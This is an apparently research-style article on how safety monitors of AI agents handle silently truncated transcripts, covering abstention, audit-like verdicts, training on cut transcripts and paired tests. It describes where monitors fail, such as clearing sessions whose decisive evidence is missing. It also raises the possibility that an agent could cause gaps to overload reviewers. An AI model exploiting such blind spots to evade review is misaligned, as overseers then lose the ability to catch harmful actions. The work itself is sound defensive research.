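| Before an action | The action runs, and any harm happens | A legitimate action waits or fails |
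| After a session | The session counts as clear and nobody returns to it | The session stays open and adds to the reviewers' work |

When a monitor reviews an action before it runs, the best default depends on whether someone can reverse the action. Auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, because the user can review those edits in version control. It sends shell commands and changes outside the folder to the classifier. When the record is incomplete, an operator could similarly allow reversible actions and hold the rest.

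Blocking can also do harm if it comes halfway through a task. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancelled a flight before discovering that they couldn't book the replacement, which left the traveller without a flight. A monitor that approved the cancellation and then blocked the new booking would cause the same problem. A monitor should check that it has the evidence for both steps before it approves the first.

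After a session ends, there is usually nothing left to block, so the monitor mainly has to decide how to label the session. "Not settled" is the better default, because a session marked "clear" drops out of the queue and lowers the operator's estimate of how much remains unreviewed.

In *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, a post on a personal blog, finisky reports that Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action if the classifier fails, takes too long or returns a malformed reply. This is a sensible default for a broken check, but silent truncation doesn't trigger it because the classifier still returns a normal reply. Anthropic warns in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier may allow a risky action when it lacks context about the user's environment.

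### Repeated denials in auto mode

When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. This limit makes occasional false alarms tolerable, since most of them require only one retry.

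Anthropic designed auto mode's three-rejection rule to stop agents that keep attempting something dangerous, but it could also catch some cases where the classifier is missing evidence. If the classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.4% and its errors were independent, it would block three harmless actions in a row about 6 times in 100 million. But errors caused by a missing message are not independent, because every retry fails for the same reason. Im's verifier rejected one customer's valid requests three times after it lost her identity check, and auto mode's rule would have sent that case to a person at the third rejection.

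A rule based on repeated denials can reveal some false alarms caused by truncation, but it can't reveal when the classifier allowed an action only because text was missing. For example, if the classifier never receives the user's instruction to leave a folder alone, it allows the deletion, and the software has no denial to count.

### The number of referrals

Suppose a monitor reviews 10,000 sessions and 20% of them are truncated. If the monitor escalates every truncated session to a person, reviewers receive 2,000 cases. If software can restore the records in 90% of those cases, only 200 need human review. At ten minutes each, that is about 33 hours of work instead of 333.

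The main objection to abstention is that it would make the monitor useless. A monitor that abstains on a fifth of its cases leaves most of the work to people, and people who keep receiving harmless cases stop reading them carefully. At the risk level in the earlier half-visible example, reviewers would find one violation in about 181 unflagged sessions. Abstaining can also discard correct verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues tested one procedure in which the same small model filled every role, and it abstained on 132 claims whose evidence was in place. As a single judge, that model had answered 63 of them correctly, though for some of those the correct answer was "not enough information".

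The experience of Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, supports the objection. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Nuro's engineers hated monitoring approval prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous. One engineer built a filter that approved the 90% of actions that were routine and sent the sensitive ones to a person. He stopped work on it when auto mode became available.

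Operators can avoid much of this workload by separating faults in the logging software from doubts about particular sessions. If a new limit on tool outputs truncates 2,000 transcripts, the result should be one report about the limit for an engineer rather than 2,000 cases for reviewers. The monitor should abstain only when the missing part could change the verdict. If a rule concerns emails and every tool call is present, a shortened test log is no reason to refer the session.

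The objection still holds for the records that nobody can restore. Referring those sessions to a person takes time and may settle very little. They may also be unusual, for example because they come from custom set-ups or crashed programs. Reviewers can start with the highest-risk sessions and leave the others marked "not settled". This gives the operator an accurate count of the unreviewed sessions, though it doesn't make them safer. A rising count could also be a warning, because an agent that can cause gaps could use them to overload the reviewers.

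### Verdicts modelled on audit opinions

Financial auditors have had to report on incomplete records for much longer than AI monitors have. IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* separates two responses to missing evidence. The auditor gives a "qualified opinion" if undetected errors could be material (large enough to matter) but not "pervasive" (roughly, spread beyond a limited part of the accounts). If they could be both material and pervasive, the auditor gives a "disclaimer of opinion", which means no opinion at all. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, kept this distinction in its *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026).

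An auditor must first try to obtain the missing evidence. If a company's managers restrict what the auditor can examine, the auditor asks them to remove the restriction and, if they refuse, looks for other ways to get the same evidence. Being unable to carry out one check doesn't count as a limitation if another provides enough evidence. This supports having a monitor try to restore a truncated transcript or find a second log before it abstains.

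The standard also requires an auditor who qualifies an opinion because of missing evidence to write "except for the possible effects of" and then refer to the problem. It prohibits "subject to" as too weak. The report must explain why the evidence is missing. An auditor who disclaims an opinion can't say that the accounts were audited, only that the company engaged the auditor to audit them.

A monitor could use similar verdicts, but it should check whether the missing part could change the verdict, however small that part is. An audit opinion covers the accounts as a whole, so a small gap usually has a limited effect. In an agent's session, a single entry can determine the verdict. Without entry 140 of a 300-entry transcript, for example, the monitor can't determine whether the agent deleted customer data.

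| Situation | Auditor's report | Monitor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows a serious problem | Qualified or adverse opinion | Flag |
| Missing evidence affects one limited question | Qualified opinion | Clear except for the named question |
| Missing evidence could change the whole result | Disclaimer of opinion | Abstain |

The monitor can clear a session with an exception when the only missing text is the output of a final test run. It can report that it found no violation but could not check the agent's claim that the tests passed. Software should store this as a separate verdict so that nobody counts it as an ordinary "clear".

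For the staging-folder session without entry 140, the report could look like this:

```
verdict: not settled
examined: 299 of 300 entries
missing: entry 140, the result of a directory listing
found: no violation in the examined entries
open question: did the folder deleted in entry 212
  hold anything other than temporary files?
next step: fetch entry 140 and run the monitor again
```

Code should fill in the "examined" and "missing" lines from the manifest, because the model can't reliably report text it never received. The model would write the finding and the open question.

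ISA 705 forbids an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole from approving one part of them in the same report, since readers could take that as reassurance about the rest. The "found" line in a monitor's report carries the same risk if a dashboard displays only "no violation". The overall verdict should come first, and the software should never show the finding without it. If the log stops at entry 200, before the deletion, the safest report is that the monitor received 200 of 300 entries and gives no verdict on the session.

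## How monitors could be trained on incomplete transcripts

In these experiments, models seldom abstained when the record could not support a verdict, even when the prompt allowed it. Rewriting the prompt also did little to help judges notice omissions in clinical notes. Developers may therefore have to train monitors to handle incomplete records. A trained monitor should ignore cuts that could not have changed its verdict and abstain when the remaining evidence doesn't settle the case.

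### Cutting and relabelling transcripts

Developers could make the training data by cutting complete transcripts on purpose. The following procedure is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tried it on a safety monitor:

1. Collect complete transcripts that reviewers have labelled, and record which entries decide each label. In the staging-folder session, these are the permission (entry 8), the directory listing (entry 140) and the deletion (entry 212).
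2. Cut each transcript with the code that the real pipeline uses, such as a cap on tool outputs or a window of recent messages. Choose the cuts without looking at the label.
3. Decide whether the remaining text still settles the verdict. A decisive fact may survive elsewhere, for example in a later message.
4. Set the new target, which is the original verdict if the text settles it and "not settled" otherwise.
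5. Keep each cut transcript in the training set with its complete twin. The two differ only in the missing text, so the monitor can't explain a difference in target by the topic or the agent's style.

Finding the decisive entries probably takes the most work. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a model for a similar task, finding the first critical error that the agent never corrected in failed web-browsing sessions. On 150 sessions that people had also labelled, the model's choice was within one step of theirs 80% of the time. Being one step off could matter here, because the transcript might be cut between the entry the model chose and the decisive one.

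Step 3 is harder for innocent sessions. Suppose the software removes a harmless directory listing from one. The developers know the listing was harmless, so they may want to keep the label "clear". But without the listing, the monitor's input may be identical to the cut version of a session in which the listing showed a link to customer data. Both versions should have the target "not settled", because labeling one of them "clear" would put two different answers for the same text in the training data.

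Developers can find such cases by editing the removed text. In the staging-folder session, they could replace the line that shows the link with an ordinary file name. If this changes the full transcript's label but leaves the cut version the same, the cut version isn't enough to determine the label. The edit has to be consistent with the remaining text, so this one would not work if the agent mentioned the link later.

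For the staging-folder session, the targets would be:

| What the software removes | Target |
|---|---|
| The output of an unrelated test run | Flag |
| The end of the listing, including the link | Not settled |
| Everything after entry 200, including the deletion | Not settled |
| The first hundred entries, including the permission | Flag if the rule forbids the deletion whatever the user said, otherwise not settled |

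### Forced verdicts and proper scoring rules

It would be simpler to skip steps 3 and 4 and keep the original label on every cut transcript. Whether that works depends on how the training scores the monitor's answers.

In a hypothetical set of 100 training sessions, an agent lists a staging folder and then empties it. A length cap cut the listings short, so all 100 transcripts look the same. In 20 sessions, the missing lines showed a link to customer data, so the original label is "violation". The other 80 contain no violation.

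If the monitor must answer "clear" or "flag" and every error counts the same, it does best by clearing all 100 sessions, which makes 20 errors. If the developers count each missed violation as five errors, clearing every session counts as 100 errors and flagging every session counts as 80, so it does best by flagging them all. The monitor has no evidence about what the folder held in either case. Real sessions would also differ in superficial ways, such as the folder's name, and the training would then reward the monitor for flagging any name that was more common among the violations.

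The monitor could instead report a probability. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a reported probability once the outcome is known, and it is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the lowest expected penalty. One example is the Brier score, which Pan and colleagues used to evaluate their monitors. If $r$ is the reported probability of a violation, and $y$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the penalty is $(r-y)^2$. For the 100 sessions, the average penalty is

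$$0.2\,(1-r)^2 + 0.8\,r^2.$$

The expected squared error is lowest when the monitor reports $r = 0.2$, where it equals 0.16, compared with 0.20 for reporting 0 and 0.80 for reporting 1. The monitor therefore learns to report 20%, the correct probability given the remaining text, even though every training label was a definite "violation" or "innocent". A folder name that is more common among violations would raise the reported probability somewhat instead of leading the monitor to make an accusation.

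Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training language models, is also proper. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, used it to train some monitors to answer "1" or "0", and took the probability of "1" as the score. They trained others by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on whether a score from 0 to 100 fell on the correct side of 50. A score of 49 on an innocent session earns the same reward as a score of 0, so this reward doesn't train the monitor to give a score of 20 when it estimates the risk at 20%. Monitors trained by the two methods ranked sessions by risk about equally well, but a monitor can rank sessions well without giving accurate probabilities.

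The learned probability also depends on how common violations are in the training data. Suppose half the training sessions are violations but only 1% of real sessions are. A reported probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Developers have to multiply those odds by 1/99, which gives a corrected probability of about 0.25%. In the earlier example, where referral was worthwhile above 0.5%, an operator who skipped this correction would send the session to a reviewer unnecessarily.

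### Training with an abstain label

With an explicit abstain label, the target for all 100 sessions is "not settled", whatever the missing lines contained. The table compares the four methods.

| Training method | Best answer for all 100 sessions |
|---|---|
| Original labels, all errors equal | Clear |
| Original labels, a miss counts as five errors | Flag |
| Original labels, proper scoring rule | 20% probability of a violation |
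| New labels | Not settled |

Suppose a cap shortens entry 140 of the staging-folder session from 2,150 characters to 800, cutting out the link. Under the scoring rule, this transcript keeps its outcome of 1, and training on it and the similar sessions teaches the monitor to report about a 20% probability of a violation. The operator can compare the corrected probability with a referral threshold and change the threshold later without retraining the monitor. With the abstain label, the training target is "not settled" and the question of what the folder held. The monitor learns to identify what the reviewer should look for, but not to estimate how likely a violation is.

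The scoring rule avoids the hardest step of the procedure, which is deciding whether each cut transcript is sufficient. However, it takes many labelled violations to teach a monitor to distinguish small risks, such as 0.1% and 0.5%. An abstain label can teach the monitor that a deletion is unverifiable without any estimate of how often such deletions turn out badly. Training a monitor to give both a probability and an abstain label seems better than choosing between them.

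Reinforcement learning can also teach abstention without new labels if mistakes score lower than abstentions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains that scoring them the same encourages guessing, since any chance of being correct is better than none. Suppose instead a correct verdict earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong verdict loses 9. A verdict that is right with probability $a$ then earns $a - 9(1-a)$ on average, which is positive only when $a$ is above 90%. Clearing the 100 sessions is right 80% of the time and so loses an average of 1 point per session, which means the monitor does better by abstaining.

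Tests of existing models suggest that ordinary training doesn't produce this behaviour. *AbstentionBench* (2025) measured how often models decline questions they can't answer. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant improved abstention overall, but not on questions that left out necessary context, the type most similar to truncated transcripts. A later stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made abstention worse. This would be expected if the rewards gave no credit for abstaining.

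*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes using a common form of reinforcement learning to train two open-weight reasoning models on questions with missing information. Afterwards, the models still sometimes recognised that a question was underspecified and answered it anyway. Developers should therefore reward a monitor for its final verdict, not just for mentioning missing text in its reasoning.

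### Monitors trained on unfinished sessions

Researchers have trained several monitors on the beginnings of sessions, which don't show the outcome. The labelling problem is similar, because the early part of a session that ends badly may contain no evidence that it will.

Pan and colleagues compared two ways of labelling such beginnings. One labelled every part of a failed session "failure", including early steps where nothing had gone wrong. The other used that label only from the decisive error onwards. They then simulated stopping each session once its predicted risk passed 50%. Monitors trained on the final outcome stopped 87.3% to 93.0% of the sessions that went on to succeed, compared with 27.6% to 28.6% for monitors trained on the decisive error.

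This is weaker evidence against keeping the original label than it looks, because the monitors were trained with cross-entropy and so should have learned the probability of eventual failure. If most sessions fail, that probability starts above 50%, and a 50% threshold stops nearly every session. Final-outcome labels train a monitor to predict whether the session will fail. Before a safety monitor accuses an agent of anything, it needs to judge whether the session has already gone wrong, which is what decisive-error labels train it to do.

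*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) trains a small neural network using only final outcomes. The network reads each step as it happens and estimates the risk that the agent will fail its task within a chosen number of further steps. With a limit of three steps, only the last four points of a failed session count as positive examples. Earlier points count as negative even if they already contain evidence of the coming failure. This labeling is reasonable for a warning system, but it would teach a safety monitor to ignore a violation early in a long session.

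With thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 10%, PrefixGuard warned of 56.1% to 93.0% of failures, depending on the benchmark. On one of the four benchmarks, the actual false-alarm rate was higher, between 10.8% and 13.1%. PrefixGuard also ranked risky moments far better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did without training, so training on partial sessions can help. But every task in the test set also appeared in training, and Huang and colleagues did not measure performance on new tasks or agents.

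Task failure is also a poor substitute for a safety label. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful customer-service sessions against five rules on tool use and found violations in 21 of them. Outcome-based training would have counted all 21 as good.

### Streaming guards

A streaming guard reads a chatbot's answer while the chatbot is still writing it and stops the answer if it becomes harmful. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one on 62,000 full and partial conversations labelled "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe". "Uncertain" is the closest published equivalent to "not settled", but the main results reduce the guard's output to a yes-or-no decision, so they don't measure how well it used that label.

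The researchers also trained a version of the guard on full answers only. Adding partial answers to the training data raised the share of harmful answers caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7% on a public test set, and from 66.9% to 89.8% on the researchers' own. This comparison doesn't include false alarms, so some of the gain could come from the guard flagging more readily. The finished guard had a fairly low false-alarm rate, 7.41% on average, and remained competitive on complete answers.

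In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained their guard, StreamGuard, on estimated probabilities of harm. For a partial answer in the training data, four models each wrote four continuations. A judge scored the 16 results for harm, and the average became the target. An opening such as "The" therefore gets a low target even if the original answer later became harmful. If every partial answer kept the final label, that opening would be labelled harmful.

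Kavumba and colleagues also tried using the most harmful continuation as the training target instead of the average. The guard then missed 3.8% of unsafe answers instead of 4.9%, but its false-alarm rate on safe answers that resemble harmful ones rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. Training a guard to assume the worst about missing text therefore leads to more false alarms, as making that assumption during monitoring does.

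A developer could fill the gaps in a transcript in the same way, but the invented text might be unrealistic, as it was when Xu's monitors generated missing values. Training on many real sessions that have been cut avoids this problem. Each session keeps its real label, and a proper scoring rule trains the monitor to predict the average label of sessions that look alike after cutting.

The streaming results may overstate how much these guards learn from partial text. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), harmful answers in typical collections are almost always harmful from the start, so a guard can do well by looking only at the user's request. In Kavumba and colleagues' timing test, the opening sentence was already harmful in 91% of cases. An agent's violation may come after hundreds of harmless steps, and the opening request is much less informative in such cases.

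### Unfinished sessions and unknown gaps

A streaming guard reads text that is known to be unfinished but complete up to the current point. If its verdict is uncertain, it can wait for the next sentence. A transcript with a silent gap has no marker showing that text is missing, where it was or how long it was, and waiting won't bring it back. The gap may also have removed an earlier permission or warning, which can't happen when only later text is missing.

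Training on unfinished sessions therefore carries over best to a monitor that approves actions before they run and has the full transcript up to that point. It should also help with a log that stops early, provided the monitor's input shows that the log is unfinished. It is much less relevant when a directory listing in the middle of a session is missing its last line.

### Artificial cuts and narrow training

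A monitor trained on artificial examples can learn to recognise how those examples were made. In *Classifier Context Rot*, the study that found more missed actions in longer transcripts, Martin and Roger also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on inputs of 65,000 tokens. One training set consisted of real coding transcripts with synthetic one-line attacks planted in them. Training on this set made GPT-4.1 much better at finding similar planted attacks, but it produced no statistically significant gain on a harder test, in which a session with a subtler attack followed a long stretch of harmless activity.

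The other training set used computer-generated logs, such as company spending records paired with a policy on which purchases needed approval. Training on them made the model slightly better at catching planted attacks but worse on the harder test, and attempts to make the logs more varied did not help. Martin and Roger suspect that the planted attacks mainly taught the model to notice commands that looked out of place. None of these transcripts had missing text, but artificial cuts could cause the same problem. If every training cut fell in the middle of a word, the monitor might learn to look for broken words and miss cuts that fell between lines.

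The choice of what to cut can reveal the answer too. If developers removed the decisive entry from violating sessions and random entries from innocent ones, a gap just before a deletion would indicate a violation. The procedure therefore selects cuts independently of the label. Generated text also needs checking. Xu built multi-step sessions whose text was meant to contain no clue to whether a leak had occurred, but an automatic check found two filler phrases that accidentally contained possible values of the customer's data. With the clues removed, monitors scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length from 2 to 64 turns. If a monitor does better than chance on sessions meant to contain no clue, the training set probably still contains one.

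A monitor may also learn to abstain out of habit instead of applying the rule it is given. In their work on cross-domain training, Martin and Roger taught a model to identify requests for harmful help and then asked it "Is the user French?" about similar conversations. It kept answering yes to the harmful ones. A monitor trained to abstain when a permission is missing might keep doing so even under a rule that makes permission irrelevant.

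General instruction training largely fixed this, but the order mattered. In one experiment, 3,000 classification examples contributed one token each, while the instruction examples contributed about 800 million tokens in total. Mixing the two diluted the classification training, while doing the classification training first preserved most of its benefit. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned through instruction training transfers poorly to new subjects, and that fine-tuning can weaken it. Developers would therefore need to check that the monitor still abstains after the second stage.

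### Long sessions and missing markers

Length limits cut long sessions more often than short ones, so a monitor could learn to abstain on every long session. Including the complete versions of truncated long transcripts in training counteracts this, as does adding short transcripts that lack evidence needed for a verdict. A heavy penalty for wrong verdicts can also lead a monitor to abstain on long sessions if it reads them poorly. When Xu supplied the evidence needed for a verdict, two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones. Under the reward that subtracts 9 points for an error, such a monitor would score best by abstaining on long sessions even when nothing was missing. Its developers would need to improve its reading of long transcripts first.

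If every cut in the training data is marked with a notice such as "[Result truncated]", the monitor may learn that a transcript without a notice is complete. It would then clear sessions more confidently than it did before this training, even when the real pipeline had silently cut text. Developers can leave the notice off some of the training cuts, which should help when a cut leaves another trace, such as a tool call without a result.

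Training can't help a monitor detect a cut that leaves no trace. Suppose 1,000 training transcripts look identical and complete, but only 950 are complete, and those are innocent. The other 50 are missing the last line of a listing, and in 10 of them that line showed a violation. With abstain labels, the same text is labeled "clear" 950 times and "not settled" 50 times, so the monitor's best answer is "clear". With a proper scoring rule, the monitor learns to report a 1% risk for all 1,000. That figure is accurate on average, but only the manifest can identify the 50 transcripts that need restoring.

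## How to test a monitor on incomplete transcripts

Developers can use a paired test to check whether a monitor trained on cut transcripts abstains when evidence is missing and still decides when nothing important is gone. The monitor reads a full transcript and, in a separate run, a copy with one known cut. Any difference between the two verdicts comes from the cut or from randomness in the monitor. Ordinary test sets are unsuitable for this check because their transcripts are either complete or have losses that nobody recorded.

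### Pairs with one controlled cut

The developers cut transcripts as they did for training, but use labelled transcripts that the monitor has not trained on. They vary the position of the cut, its size, the type of material it removes and whether a notice marks it. Combining three positions, three sizes and three types of material, each with and without a notice, would produce 54 versions of every transcript, so it is more practical to pick a standard cut and change one thing at a time.

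A cut is decisive if the remaining text is not enough to determine the verdict, as when the staging-folder session loses the line that shows the link. Otherwise, the cut is harmless. The test needs to pair each decisive cut with a harmless one of the same size and type, such as the removal of the last line from some other directory listing. Without these pairs, a monitor could pass by abstaining whenever any listing was cut.

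The developers should also run the monitor twice on each full transcript to see how often its verdict changes when the input hasn't. The judges that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes gave the same verdict on the same note across runs 93.2% of the time. In *trajectory-judge*, a newer version of the software that runs the model changed one judge's decision on 111 of 400 identical inputs. The developers should therefore use the same software version for both runs in a pair.

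When testing cuts that leave no trace in the text, developers should turn on the manifest check and score it together with the monitor. If the pipeline has no manifest, they should still count the failures.

### Four measures

Two of the measures apply to harmless cuts and two to decisive ones:

- **Verdict changes:** the share of harmless cuts after which the monitor switches between "clear" and "flag".
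- **Needless abstentions:** the share of harmless cuts after which the monitor abstains, although it gave a verdict on the full transcript.
- **Unsupported clearances:** the share of decisive cuts after which the monitor clears the session, even if the session was in fact innocent.
- **Correct abstentions:** the share of decisive cuts after which the monitor abstains.

A single consistency score would hide the difference between the two kinds of cut. When Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the evidence from a small fact-checking judge, it still gave 43 verdicts, and 33 of them matched its verdicts on the full evidence. A consistency score would count those 33 as successes.

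Suppose developers test two monitors on 200 invented pairs, half with harmless cuts and half with decisive ones. In each half, 90 sessions are innocent and 10 contain a violation. Both monitors judge every full transcript correctly. Monitor A treats every transcript as complete, while monitor B has learned to abstain. The last column shows a monitor that abstains on every cut transcript.

| Result | Monitor A | Monitor B | Always abstains |
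|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes after harmless cuts | 2 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Needless abstentions | 0 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Unsupported clearances | 100 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Correct abstentions | 0 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Flags after decisive cuts | 0 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Accuracy, counting abstentions as wrong | 94.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
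| Accuracy on the verdicts given | 94.0% | 93.5% | No verdicts |

A verdict counts as accurate here if it matches the label of the full transcript. Monitor A scores 94% because it clears all 100 sessions with decisive cuts, and 90 of them happen to be innocent. Monitor B clears ten of those sessions, nine of them innocent, and flags five, one of them a violation. Even with its abstentions excluded, Monitor B gets 100 of 107 verdicts right, or about 93.5%, which is slightly below Monitor A's score.

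Monitor A missed ten violations and monitor B missed one. In the earlier example, a missed violation cost 1,000 and a review, which always finds a violation if there is one, cost 5. At those costs, A's misses total 10,000, while B's one miss and 93 reviews total 1,465. False alarms would have to be very expensive for B to cost more than A.

A hundred decisive cuts give only a rough estimate of the rate of unsupported clearances. Ten in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 17%, and the range widens when developers split the results by type of cut. When they compare two conditions on the same pairs, at least six verdicts must change, all in the same direction, for an exact test to reach the usual 5% significance level.

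### A silent gap in a record of documents

The closest published experiment used documents rather than transcripts. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had four models check whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. Each model received the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. In some conditions it also received a line from a record of replacements, from which the researchers had deleted 24 of 48 entries. For a deleted entry, the line listed the old standard as still in force.

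The deletion left the two documents untouched, so a judge could often still find the error by reading them. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each judge caught. The last two columns give the number of false alarms on 48 correct answers, which cited older standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

| Judge | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the incomplete record | Caught with the record and a warning | False alarms, no warning | False alarms, warning |
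|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and they usually missed the error without reporting any problem. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not restore any judge to its earlier level. If monitors behave the same way, a list of the user's permissions and prohibitions with a silent gap could be worse than no list.

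Warning the judges that the record might omit some replacements restored most of the lost catches for three of them, but it also brought back their false alarms. Shah and colleagues think the judges mostly went back to ignoring the record. A test that counted only catches would have made the warning look like a complete fix.

Two details of this experiment are worth copying. First, a judge got credit for a catch only if it gave the right reason, which was that a newer document had replaced the cited one. Similarly, a monitor that flags the staging-folder session because of the file deletions shouldn't get credit for noticing the customer data. Second, the researchers repeated the test with another random set of deletions. Claude kept 10 of its 11 catches in the pilot but only 9 of 17 in the main run, mostly because the two runs deleted different entries, so the choice of a dozen deletions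 can make the same monitor look robust or fragile.

### Why a valid cut is hard to make

Deleting an entry that contains a fact may not remove the fact from the transcript, because it may also appear elsewhere. Fox and colleagues faced this problem when they built a benchmark that needed clinical notes certain to lack a particular fact. They had one model list every place where a note stated each fact, and a model from another company check the lists. The second model corrected the lists for 419 of 1,791 facts. After these corrections, 574 facts (32%) appeared in more than one place, as did about half of the details they graded as critical and easy for a note-writer to get wrong.

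They then tried to remove 126 facts completely, and a panel of models judged only 71 of the attempts successful. The other 55 failed for one or more reasons: the fact was still present in 29, the note no longer read naturally in 28, the edit also removed other facts in 18, and some of the deleted text did not state the target fact in 15. Some attempts failed because the target was really several facts, such as a patient's whole surgical and medical history.

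Partial removals had the same problem. The researchers removed the main statement of a fact from 151 notes and meant to leave exactly one other mention in each. In 71 of those notes, the panel found more than one remaining mention.

A transcript is likely to repeat the same fact in several places. A folder's name, for example, can appear in a command, its output, the agent's next message and the final summary. Developers therefore have to check the whole cut transcript, including entries far from the cut, before they call a cut decisive. They should also check whether a reader could infer the removed fact from what remains. *PROSE* (2026), a paper on bias in models that predict legal judgments, includes a useful template for this, a prompt for removing evidence from criminal cases. Under that prompt, a fact still counts as supported if a reader can infer it from the rest of the case. When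 the shortened case is still meant to support the charge, the model must list each deletion and explain why the remaining facts are sufficient.

The checker should read only the cut version. When Fox and colleagues also gave their checker the original consultation, it kept reporting that the fact was present, because the consultation contained it.

Monitor tests should differ from the clinical benchmark in two ways. First, if a decisive fact survives elsewhere in a transcript after a cut, developers can usually relabel the cut as harmless and keep the pair, whereas Fox and colleagues discarded failed removals. Second, Fox and colleagues rejected notes that looked edited, but real truncation often leaves broken words or a tool call without a result, so removing those traces would make the test less realistic.

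A model's opinion isn't enough to establish that a case is undecidable. Xu asked two leading models to check an early version of the test on leaked customer data, and both approved all 40 scenarios. A count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance by picking the larger or later value. Fixing this overturned three of Xu's findings. Developers can run a similar check by training a simple classifier to guess the original labels from transcripts whose decisive evidence has been cut. The classifier should do no better than always guessing the more common label.

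### DEMM-Bench and false claims of sufficiency

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests whether a program can recognise when an agent's records are insufficient to answer questions about a single decision, such as who authorised it and which policy applied. Eight of the 64 synthetic cases are complete. In the other 56, software has removed part of the evidence or made it contradictory.

A program that accepted any case with a trace of the decision wrongly declared the evidence sufficient in 48 of the 64 cases (75%), as did one that accepted any record in a valid format. A third, which looked for a signed log entry, was wrong in 50%. A program that always answered "insufficient" would never make this mistake, so Solozobov also reports how often each program rejects sufficient evidence. Counting needless abstentions in the paired test likewise exposes a monitor that always abstains.

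The benchmark is small, and its one independent author, Solozobov, also designed the scoring program it evaluates. The labels come from fixed rules, and Solozobov did not run a language model as a judge. For the three weak programs, all eight cases with the same type of damage had the same outcome, so the 64 cases are closer to eight separate results. A stricter checklist that required four kinds of document was correct on all 64 cases. The 75% illustrates the mistake of treating a log as sufficient because it exists, but it doesn't estimate how often real monitors make that mistake.

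### What two agent benchmarks remove

Two recent benchmarks test judges of agents' work and control what the judge receives. The first, trajectory-judge, plants single faults in the sessions of a simulated customer-support agent. The second, AgentMonBench, comes from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) and asks a monitor to find decisions by a coding agent that the user should check. AgentMonBench has three parts with 100 examples each.

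| Test | What the judge receives | What the designers remove |
|---|---|---|
| trajectory-judge, reply only | The request and the final reply | Every step in between |
| trajectory-judge, all steps | The full session | Nothing |
| AgentMonBench, SpecGAP | The code and a task document | Usually four or five requirements from the document |
| AgentMonBench, SilentSwap | The full document and altered code | Nothing, but five behaviours in the code no longer match the document |
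| AgentMonBench, FeedbackTrace | A real session up to the user's objection | The objection and everything after it |

In trajectory-judge, 200 of the 300 faults leave the final reply unchanged. For those faults, a judge that reads only the request and reply gets the same text as in the matching fault-free session. It flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the fault-free sessions just as often, so it had detected nothing. Without the fault-free sessions for comparison, the 76% would have looked like a fairly good result.

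The judge's instructions also affected the results. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 fault-free sessions, a difference of 100 percentage points. When it was told to judge only the reply, the difference between its flag rates on the faults and on the matching fault-free sessions was 69 points. Developers should therefore keep the instructions identical when they compare full and cut transcripts. The judges had to label every session as faulty or fault-free, so the benchmark can't measure abstention.

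SpecGAP is the part of AgentMonBench most like a test of silent truncation, because it deletes requirements from a document without marking the deletions, and its designers check that no equivalent statement remains. But the code still implements the deleted requirements, so a monitor can find the gap by comparing the code with the document. The best of eight models, using a tool that organises the evidence, scored 0.56 out of 1 at identifying the missing requirements.

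FeedbackTrace drops the end of a session, but the monitor's task is to find a decision made before the cut, so the answer is still in the transcript. It also has two versions of each session, one starting from the user's first request and one from the latest. Comparing a monitor's answers on the two would test how it handles a missing beginning, though the main results don't report them separately.

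### Parts already tried on monitors of AI agents

Researchers have tried several pieces of the paired test on monitors, but apparently never the whole of it.

| Part of the test | Closest published work |
|---|---|
| The same actions with more and less context | Caldwell and colleagues gave eight judges five amounts of context |
| Removing tool outputs and restoring them | Han and colleagues, with a prompt that disclosed the omission |
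| Silently shortened and full transcripts | Im regraded 120 customer-service sessions, without separating harmless from decisive cuts |
| Abstention on an insufficient record | Xu, on invented cases in which the transcript had never contained the evidence |
| Unmarked cuts known to be decisive | None found |
| Needless abstentions after harmless cuts | None found |
| Known cuts in live traffic | None found |

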